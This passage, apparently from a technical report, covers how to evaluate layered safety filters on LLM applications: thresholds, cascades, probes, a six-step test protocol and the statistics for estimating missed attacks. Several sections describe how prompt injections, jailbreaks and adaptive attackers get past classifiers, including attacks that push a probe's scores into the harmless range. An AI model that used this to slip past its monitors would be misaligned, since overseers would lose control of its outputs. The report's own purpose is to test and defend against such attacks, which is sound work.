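An application has to use its thresholds on whatever arrives, while a researcher can choose a new threshold for each benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa show how much difference this makes. They scored their detector, Gate, with one threshold throughout, then re-tuned it on individual datasets to match competitors' false positive rates:

| Dataset | Samples | F1 with one threshold | F1 after re-tuning | False positive rate after re-tuning |
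|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (indirect injection) | 125 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| ILION-Bench (role-play prompts) | 400 | 74.6% | 83.6% | 7.9% |

On BIPIA, re-tuning the thresholds would lift Gate from seventh of 16 systems to above the best published score. But part of the gain is artificial, because Goehausen and Sousa chose the new thresholds on the same samples they scored, which they acknowledge is double-dipping. The higher ILION-Bench score also comes with a false positive rate far above the 1% limit they set for the detector as a whole.

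At a fixed threshold, the false block rate still depends on the test data. Gate's rate was 1.0% over all the data, but 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts for testing false alarms, and 1.4% on harmless prompts from WildGuard. The gap is larger for Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor. According to Goehausen and Sousa, Lakera advertises a rate of 0.1–0.2%, measured on its own benchmark after calibration for each customer, while outside researchers found 12.4% on NotInject and 17.4% on the WildGuard prompts.

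Gate's results probably overstate its performance. Its developers trained it on four fifths of the pooled benchmark data at a time and tested it on the rest, so it had seen examples similar to those in the test. When they left ILION-Bench out of training entirely, Gate's score on that dataset fell well below the average for other datasets. They also give two different accounts of which data they used to choose the single threshold, and they did not test Gate against attackers who adapt to it.

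### Blocking on either verdict or on both

So far the application has blocked whatever either filter flags. It could instead block only when both do. The table applies each rule to a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks. The filters are the invented pair from the arithmetic section, which catch 70% and 60% of attacks and both flag 45%. Their false block rates are 2% and 3%, and their false alarms are independent:

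| Rule | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter alone | 700 | 19,980 | 3.4% |
| Output filter alone | 600 | 29,970 | 2.0% |
| Either filter flags | 850 | 49,351 | 1.7% |
| Both filters flag | 450 | 599 | 43% |

Requiring both verdicts removes nearly all false blocks, but it lets through more than half of the attacks. The reduction would be smaller if the filters make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the output filter would also flag everything the input filter wrongly flags, leaving the false block rate at 2%.

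The rule also makes sense only for failures that both filters can detect, such as jailbreaks, because it never blocks a failure that one of them can't detect. If one filter flags everything, as the original Prompt Guard did in Xin and colleagues' test, the result depends entirely on the other.

A team can apply different rules to different failures. For example, it might block a payment if the injection detector alone flags a problem, but refuse a question about medicines only if both detectors do.

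### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger filter

In a cascade, a fast filter checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate filter, which decides. Both filters must also flag a case here before it is blocked, but the first threshold can be very low because a false alarm at that stage uses computing time instead of causing a refusal.

Suppose the first filter in a cascade flags 98% of attacks and 10% of legitimate requests. The stronger filter then reads about a tenth of the traffic, and the cascade blocks no more legitimate requests than the stronger filter would alone. But the 2% of attacks that the first filter misses never reach the stronger one, so the cascade cannot catch more than 98%.

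Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade for Claude in which the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the second classifier as 1, the average cost per exchange is:

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade uses less than half as much compute as running the stronger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute. Its developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

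A later version uses a probe, which reads the main model's internal states at almost no extra cost, as the first stage. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score combines both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With this formula, a strong probe signal can change a borderline classifier verdict. The probe alone raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason to use it to pass cases on rather than block them.

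Cascades make delays uneven. Gate is also a cascade, and about 90% of its requests finish after the first stage. Its median delay is 53 milliseconds, but one request in 20 takes 571 milliseconds or more.

### Handing the input score to the output filter

An input filter is often unsure about a message. If it lets such a message through, the application can make the output check stricter for that request.

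Suppose the input filter marks 80% of attacks and 5% of legitimate requests as suspicious without blocking them. At a high threshold, the output filter catches 50% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. At a low threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly blocks 2%. The application uses the low threshold only for suspicious requests. If the output filter's rates are the same for both groups of requests, the results are:

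- Detection: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 74%
- False blocks: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

This keeps most of the low threshold's detection with about a tenth of its false blocks.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, use a version of this idea in a three-layer framework for chatbots that answer from a store of documents. The input layer blocks messages with a high injection score and flags less certain ones. The context layer labels each part of the prompt by its source and scans the retrieved documents. The output layer checks the reply for leaked instructions, harmful content and other signs of a successful attack. If the message was flagged, the framework sends the reply to a human reviewer.

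They tested it on 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions with three models. The attacks were fixed, and nobody adapted them to the defence. The table shows averages over the models:

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
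| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The input and output layers clearly work better together than alone. If they stopped attacks independently, 23.9% of attacks would succeed, which is fairly close to the measured 26.7%. But Ahmed and colleagues did not test the two layers together without the flag passed between them, so the results don't show whether passing it helps.

The false block rates are hard to believe. Adding the input layer to the other two should not lower the rate from 7.4% to 4.8%, because any harmless question that the input layer passes still goes through the same later checks. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer injections reaching the output layer, but the harmless questions contain no injections. The difference is only about six of 224 questions.

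Other figures in the paper need correcting. The paper claims that the layers together reduce attack success by more than the sum of their separate reductions, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 points and the combined reduction is 60.1. The listed attack sources supply 2,240 samples, while the dataset table has 2,840. These errors make the 4.8% weak evidence that a third layer can reduce false blocks.

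### One classifier that reads the whole exchange

A team can also avoid combining verdicts by giving one classifier both the prompt and the reply. WildGuard's false alarms fell by more than half when it read both. Wang and colleagues compared three guards that can read either one side or both, and each raised fewer false alarms on OR-Bench when it read both.

The table shows the results for all three guards. In the false alarm columns, 1 marks the guard with the fewest false alarms in the study and 0 the one with the most. The attack success rates are for Llama-3-8B, an open model on which 23.7% of attacks succeeded without a guard:

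| Guard | False alarm score, prompt only | False alarm score, both sides | Attack success, prompt only | Attack success, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.76 | 0.95 | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.46 | 0.91 | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.56 | 0.91 | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Reading both the prompt and the reply greatly reduced false alarms and hardly changed how many attacks succeeded. The attack figures are averages over nine methods. Three of these adjusted their prompts during the attack, and one of the three was limited to 200 queries. X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack, succeeded in more than 90% of attempts whichever way the guards worked. Reading both also took longer, because the guard in this study had to wait for the complete reply.

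#### Why Anthropic changed its design

Anthropic's figures come from its own tests. Its first system used separate input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had outside testers, who knew how the system was built, attack an early version for more than 3,000 hours. In a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few operators could have used it. The improved version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

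Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers still considered the attacks a serious weakness, because the loss of capability varied so much that an attacker might find a version that reduced it less.

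They therefore replaced both classifiers with one that checks the prompt first and then rereads the growing exchange as the model writes. It needed no special training, since their existing input classifier already worked well in this role. The table gives their figures for the four designs whose attack results appeared earlier, with computing cost relative to the separate classifiers:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
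|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Moving to one classifier halved refusals but increased computation by half, because a larger model had to process the replies. The cascade and the probe then reduced the computation. Part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, and replacing the second-stage classifier alone cut its computation to a third.

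Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper. Reading input and output together explains at most a small part of that drop, since the separate classifiers in their own comparison refused only 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, and the two papers used different rules about what to block.

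Even a false block rate of 0.05% can mean that most refusals are mistakes if attacks are rare enough. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the system caught 95% of those requests, it would stop about 10 attacks and 500 legitimate requests per million. Only about 2% of its refusals would be correct, the same share as for the pair with a 4.94% false block rate and one attack per 1,000 requests.

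## Designing the test and reporting the result

A team needs counts from its own application to choose thresholds and combining rules sensibly, and public benchmarks rarely supply these counts. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out a framework for testing the safety of LLM applications, notes that most safety benchmarks test the model without the system around it. HarmBench, for example, leaves out separate filters, although its developers recognise them as an important defence.

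The steps below use a fictional example, a broadband company's support chatbot. It answers customers' questions, reads documents they upload, and can credit their accounts.

### A protocol in six steps

#### 1. List the failures and weight them

The team first lists the failures that must not happen and weights each by how bad it would be. The broadband company might weight an abusive reply at 1, an unauthorised credit at 5, instructions for something dangerous at 10, and customer data sent to a stranger at 20. These weights determine where test cases are most useful and which pair of thresholds is best. The team should set them before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a filter the team has already bought.

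#### 2. Collect attacks, harmful replies and legitimate requests

Each failure on the list needs its own test cases, and each case has to enter the application where a real input would. If an instruction is planted in a document, the test should upload that document, because the application may split or shorten the text before it reaches the filter.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), Changi Airport's AskMax chatbot has four modules, which screen travellers' queries, retrieve airport information, write the reply with an LLM, and review the reply. A tester who sent prompts straight to the LLM would skip the other three modules.

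Testing the output filter on abusive replies requires a different method because a modern model rarely insults a customer. Testers can replace the model's own replies with stored abusive ones and check whether the filter stops them.

The legitimate requests should come from the application's own traffic where privacy rules allow, with extra cases from groups that filters are likely to block wrongly, such as angry customers. General text is a poor substitute, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when they used it to set their thresholds.

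#### 3. Run four arms

The team then runs every case through four versions of the application:

| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No filter | How often attacks succeed against the model alone |
| Input filter only | How much harm and how many legitimate requests the input filter stops |
| Output filter only | The same for the output filter, including on attacks that the input filter would have blocked |
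| Both filters | What users and attackers actually face |

Without the first arm, a team can't tell whether a filter prevents harm or just blocks attacks that the model would have refused. The two middle arms show what the application would lose if the team removed either filter. The team also runs legitimate requests through all four arms and counts any that get no useful answer as refusals, whether a filter or the model caused them.

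Models usually write a slightly different reply each time, so the team should run each case several times per arm.

#### 4. Run both filters in shadow mode

The totals from the four arms don't show which attacks both filters would have caught. In shadow mode, the input filter logs its verdicts without blocking anything, so the output filter can also be tested on requests that would otherwise have been blocked. This gives the number of attacks caught by both filters, by only the input filter, by only the output filter, and by neither. Joint and incremental detection are calculated from these four counts.

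If the filters only block, the team can also use one shadow run to predict the result of every arm, then compare those predictions with the results of the arms it ran. A large difference suggests that a filter does something besides blocking, such as redacting text or making the model retry, or that an outage affected one of the runs.

An agent in shadow mode will carry out the attacks that its filters flag, so the test needs simulated accounts and mailboxes. On live traffic, the application can keep blocking as usual and generate the blocked reply only for the log, with its tools switched off.

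#### 5. Judge the outcomes separately

The next step is to decide which attempts caused harm. A script can check the simulated account for an unauthorised credit, but people or a separate model must read the replies to identify dangerous or abusive ones, without seeing either filter's result. They should also read the replies that the filters flagged, because that is the only way to tell whether a block prevented harm.

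#### 6. Attack the whole pipeline

Steps 1 to 5 measure how the application handles a fixed set of attacks. In the final step, a tester who knows the defences attacks the complete application and changes the attack based on the results. This step comes last because the tester should face the thresholds the company intends to use.

Based on its experiments on agent hijacking, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends adaptive tests, because new weaknesses can appear after developers fix the known ones. It also recommends repeating each attack and reporting results for each task as well as the average.

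### How certain the results are

#### Intervals for joint and incremental detection

In the invented example from the arithmetic section, two filters together missed 150 of 1,000 attacks, so joint detection was 85%. If the attacks were independent draws from the traffic of interest, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 82.7% to 87.1%.

The incremental detection rate was 50%, with a wider interval of 44.4% to 55.6% because it is based only on the 300 attacks that the input filter missed. The better the input filter, the more attacks a team needs to measure what the output filter adds. For example, if the input filter catches 95% of 1,000 attacks, only 50 are left for measuring the output filter's contribution.

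Filters can miss nothing in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so a test with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no misses.

#### Testing the gain from a second filter

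Suppose the team runs 400 attacks with the input filter only and again with both filters, and gets these results:

| | Harm with both filters | No harm with both filters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with input filter only | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No harm with input filter only | 6 | 354 | 360 |
| Total | 26 | 374 | 400 |

Six attacks succeeded only with both filters in place. The output filter probably didn't cause this, since the model can write a harmful reply on one run and a harmless one on the next.

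McNemar's test uses only the 26 attacks whose outcome changed. If the output filter made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then occur about 0.9% of the time, so the observed split is good evidence that the filter helps.

If the team treated the two runs as separate samples, it would compare 40 out of 400 with 26 out of 400. A difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the filter had no effect, so the team might wrongly drop a useful filter. Pairing works better here because it removes the variation between easy and hard attacks.

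In shadow mode, both configurations use the same replies, so adding a second filter that only blocks can't increase harm. The team therefore doesn't need to test whether the filter reduces harm and only needs an interval for the size of the reduction.

#### Counting templates instead of prompts

Attack sets often contain many prompts written from a few templates, for instance one role-play script with 50 different requests inserted. If a filter detects the script, it will probably catch most of the 50, so they provide far less evidence than 50 unrelated attacks.

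A common approximation for the number of independent cases is:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a template, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of prompts is 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. The interval for a joint miss rate of 15% then runs from about 6% to 24%, instead of the 13% to 17% it would be if the results were independent.

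The bootstrap gives an interval without an estimate of ρ. The team draws 20 templates at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate over all the prompts in the draw. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also resamples whatever unit the test was designed around. If human testers wrote the attacks, that unit may be the tester.

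Reusing templates also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, a test with no misses can't rule out a miss rate of 9.5%.

NIST's AI 800-3 report applied a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. In a filter test, a mixed model can include a separate term for each template.

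No interval covers attacks unlike those in the set. An interval from 20 role-play scripts gives no information about planted documents.

#### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If 2% of attempts cause harm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure can be much lower or higher. Suppose one goal in ten succeeds on 20% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at a randomly chosen goal is only about 10%, because more attempts don't help with the other nine.

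An attacker who sees which wording the application blocks can make the fiftieth attempt much better than the first. According to NIST, participants in the public contest on hijacking agents made more than 250,000 attempts, and roughly 3% succeeded. That average combines first guesses with attacks that participants had refined for days.

The team should therefore measure success over repeated attempts directly, by picking a set of goals, allowing a fixed number of attempts at each, and reporting the share of goals achieved at least once.

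### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the model writes 100 harmful replies and the output filter blocks 80 of them. If the same filter then judges the replies that got through, it will pass the other 20 again. The measured residual harm will be zero no matter how many harmful replies the filter missed. A separate judge that shares the filter's training data will probably repeat some of the filter's mistakes.

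An independent judge also makes mistakes, but a team can correct for them on average. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

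Suppose the judge labels 50 of 1,000 attempts harmful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is:

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

About 23 attempts therefore caused harm. The judge found 21 of those and wrongly labelled about 29 harmless attempts as harmful. When real harm is rare, even a small false alarm rate can account for most of the harm a judge reports.

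The team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 harmful and 300 harmless labelled replies, Lee and colleagues' interval for this example runs from 0% to 4.9%. With 2,000 harmless replies, it narrows to between 0.7% and 4.3%. They recommend a pilot of about ten replies of each kind to find out which kind needs more labels. In this example, the harmless replies clearly need more.

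If people can read the replies, 350 readings are enough instead of 2,100. They read all 50 replies that the judge labelled harmful and a random 300 of the other 950. If they confirm that 21 of the 50 are harmful and find no harm among the 300, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed at most about nine more. Residual harm is then between 2.1% and 3.0%.

#### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate stays reliable when the share of harmful replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that those error rates can differ a lot between models. When one judge marked biology answers from two models, its sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a high-confidence estimate that the wrong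 model was better.

The same problem could affect the four arms. Filters tend to remove blatant harm and leave subtle harm, which a judge is also more likely to miss. Suppose 20 harmful replies pass both filters and the judge recognises 12. A team that measured the judge's sensitivity as 95% in the arm without filters would correct the count only to about 13. The team needs human labels from each arm to measure the judge's sensitivity in that arm.

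### Estimating misses in live traffic

A test set can't cover everything that users and attackers will send, so a team also needs an estimate from live traffic. Reviewers can count false positives by reading what the filters flag, but nobody labels the attacks that both filters missed.

#### Random audits

Reading a random sample of unflagged requests works for finding common failures but not rare ones. In the earlier example of a million requests, the two filters blocked 950 of 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocked 49,350 legitimate requests, which leaves 949,700 unflagged requests, 50 of them attacks. Reviewers would have to read about 19,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find one attack.

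If reviewers read 2,000 items and find none that both filters missed, the total number missed could still be about 1,400. The pair's detection rate could then be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

#### Sampling by filter score

Reviewers can find more attacks by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. To get an unbiased estimate of the total number of attacks, they divide the requests into groups by score, review a random sample from each group, multiply the share of attacks in each sample by the size of its group, and add the results.

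Suppose 9,700 of the unflagged requests scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 970 of these and find four attacks, which suggests about 40 in the group. They use the rest of their time to read 1,030 of the 940,000 low-scoring requests and find none. The estimate is now 40 missed attacks, but the low-scoring group could still contain about 2,700. That is more than the simple audit allowed for, because reviewers read fewer of those requests.

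Sampling by score finds attacks that a filter only narrowly misses. It is much weaker at finding attacks that the filter scores as clearly harmless, and attacks can easily get such scores. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was good at telling plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, but their attack moved the probe's scores into the harmless range.

#### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to two filters running in shadow mode, treating what each filter flags as one catch.

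Suppose reviewers confirm that the input filter flagged 300 attacks and the output filter flagged 200, with 120 in common. The output filter therefore caught 120 of the input filter's 300, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all attacks, its 200 would imply a total of 500. Chapman's version of the formula makes a small correction for bias:

total = (300 + 1)(200 + 1) / (120 + 1) − 1 ≈ 499

The filters caught 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different attacks, so about 119 got past both. Allowing for sampling error alone, that number could be anywhere from roughly 76 to 162.

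The calculation assumes that the two filters catch attacks independently. Three invented pairs from the arithmetic section, each facing 1,000 attacks or other harmful cases, show what happens when they don't:

| Pair | Flagged by each filter | Flagged by both | Actually missed | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (φ = 0.13) | 700 and 600 | 450 | 150 | 83 |
| Overlapping (φ = 0.81) | 500 and 500 | 452 | 452 | 5 |
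| Complementary (φ = −0.64) | 500 and 500 | 90 | 90 | 1,847 |

When the filters share blind spots, they agree on most of what they catch, so they seem to have missed little. In the overlapping pair, almost half of the cases got through, but the estimate of missed cases is five. A kind of attack that neither filter can detect doesn't change any of the three counts, however common it is. When the filters specialise in different failures, their small overlap makes the estimate far too high.

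Separate estimates for each kind of case can fix the second problem. In the complementary pair, one filter flagged 450 of the 500 injections and the other flagged 50, with 45 flagged by both. These counts give an estimate of 44 missed injections, against a true number of 45. Separating the cases helps less with shared blind spots, because the team may not know what makes an attack hard.

An independent source, such as customer complaints or fraud reports, can reveal some of the incidents that both filters missed. If customers report 40 incidents and both filters missed 30 of them, the pair misses more than one would estimate from the overlap between what the two filters flag.

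Reviewers also have to remove false alarms before counting. If the two filters make different mistakes, many legitimate requests will be flagged by only one of them, and counting those requests raises the estimated total.

#### CorrectGuard: checking verdicts without labels

All these methods need somebody to read users' messages, which contracts and privacy rules may forbid. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether, in an "eyes-off" setting where no person sees the input, a separate model could predict when a guardrail's verdict is wrong.

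The separate model receives a text and the guardrail's verdict on it, and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It learns from labelled public data. Faulkner and colleagues used 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, and held out each in turn, so the model always faced a kind of data it had not seen. The table compares the guardrails' own accuracy with the best results, which came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt:

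| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Accuracy at judging its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 billion) | 69% | 83% |

The first column is the right baseline because it shows how often a model would be correct if it accepted every verdict. The gains are uneven. For Qwen3Guard, the best version helped on only six of the 13 datasets.

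Because there are only two labels, GPT-5.4 was labelling a text unsafe whenever it marked a "safe" verdict as wrong. It was therefore acting as a second, stronger guardrail, and a team that can afford to run it on everything could also use it to block unsafe text.

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that CorrectGuard is better at ranking verdicts than at measuring a guardrail's overall accuracy. Some smaller models in the study gave a probability that each verdict was correct, and even the best of these models were off by about 21 percentage points on average. An application could accept the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts, with at most one in ten of those wrong, and send the rest to a stronger check.

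They also tried a stricter setting in which no model could read the text either, only a noisy numerical representation of it. At the same error rate, this setting kept 14% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and under 2% for the other two guardrails.

The study used public datasets and open guardrails instead of live traffic and commercial products. It also examined one guardrail at a time, so a team with two filters would still need to learn whether CorrectGuard finds the cases that both miss.

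### An example report

The broadband company's report might look like this, with invented figures. The input filter is an injection detector that reads customers' messages and uploaded documents, and the output filter checks only the reply for harmful or abusive text.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Application | Support chatbot, release 4.2, system prompt of 14 September 2026 |
| Main model | Fixed version, dated 1 August 2026 |
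| Input filter | Version 2.1, flags scores of 0.90 and above |
| Output filter | Version 5.0, flags scores of 0.70 and above |
| Fixed attacks | 1,200 prompts from 120 templates, written without knowledge of the filters |
| Adaptive attacker | Two testers, 40 hours each, who knew both filters and saw every block message; up to 50 attempts per goal |
| Judge | Account and mailbox checks for credits and data; two people for replies |
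| Next test | After any change to the model, prompt or filters, and at least every three months |

The detection rates come from shadow mode:

| Failure mode | Cases | Input filter | Output filter | Incremental detection | Joint detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised credit, from a customer's message | 400 | 85.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% (2 of 60) | 85.5% |
| Data sent to a stranger, from an uploaded document | 400 | 70.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% (0 of 120) | 70.0% |
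| Dangerous instructions, from a jailbreak | 400 | 75.0% | 17.0% | 24.0% (24 of 100) | 81.0% |
| Abusive reply, inserted by testers | 200 | 2.0% | 86.0% | 86.2% (169 of 196) | 86.5% |

The next table shows how many of the 400 attacks in each of the first three rows caused harm. The intervals come from resampling the templates.

| Failure mode | No filter | Input only | Output only | Both (residual harm) | 95% interval | Adaptive attacker |
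|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised credit | 92 | 12 | 92 | 12 (3.0%) | 1.0–5.5% | 9 of 20 goals |
| Data sent to a stranger | 72 | 20 | 72 | 20 (5.0%) | 2.0–8.8% | 13 of 20 goals |
| Dangerous instructions | 60 | 14 | 10 | 4 (1.0%) | 0.0–2.5% | 3 of 20 goals |

Of 3,000 legitimate conversations, the input filter falsely blocked 33 (1.1%) and the output filter 21 (0.7%). Both filters blocked six of the same conversations, so together they blocked 48, or 1.6% (interval 1.2% to 2.1%). Among 500 angry complaints, they blocked 19, or 3.8%.

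The output filter flagged only 17% of jailbreaks because the model refused most of them. Of the 60 replies that were harmful, it flagged 50. It also reduced the harmful cases left after the input filter from 14 to four. It had no effect on attacks involving credits or data because it doesn't check tool calls.

With the weights from the first step, the remaining harm is 12 × 5 for credits, 20 × 20 for data and 4 × 10 for dangerous instructions, or 500 in total. Data sent to strangers accounts for 400 of that. The company should therefore work next on checking outgoing tool calls, or stop the chatbot from sending data to outside addresses at all. A stricter output threshold would only add false blocks.

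Abusive replies need a separate calculation because testers inserted them. The pair of filters missed 27 of the 200 inserted replies, or 13.5%. With no filter, the model wrote an abusive reply in three of the 3,000 legitimate conversations. If the inserted replies resemble real ones, a customer would receive an abusive reply in about one conversation in 7,400 with both filters on. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three cases.

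### What official guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closest to covering everything in this report. This UK government proposal has five steps for companies that develop advanced models: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute accepts red-teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components", as well as tests on fixed datasets, and it wants outsiders to gather or review some of the evidence.

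The example report describes the safeguards, gives evidence for both the parts and the whole, and sets a date for the next test. It falls short of the institute's standard because it sets no limit on residual harm and nobody outside the company checked the results. The institute's later work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, connects test results to release decisions through an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The broadband company could make this connection just by deciding beforehand that it won't release the chatbot if more than 1% of the document attacks succeed. This version would fail because 5% of them succeeded.

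Singapore's guidance is aimed more directly at applications. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the media and technology regulator IMDA, includes separate tests of the application's output under direct attacks and under indirect injections, which correspond to the arm with both filters. It also includes a component test for input filters, which corresponds to the input filter's own detection rate.

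NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that the United States published in January 2026. The draft covers measurement more than safeguards, including how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that go no further than the evidence.

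*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and has the support of government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It explicitly leaves out safeguard testing and agents, but its advice to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample still applies.

Outside government, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results for each category of risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. The example report includes both, for a much less dangerous application.

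None of these documents appears to call for measuring incremental detection or the overlap between two filters' misses. A company could follow all of them, report good scores for each filter and for the complete application, and still not know whether its second filter catches anything the first misses.
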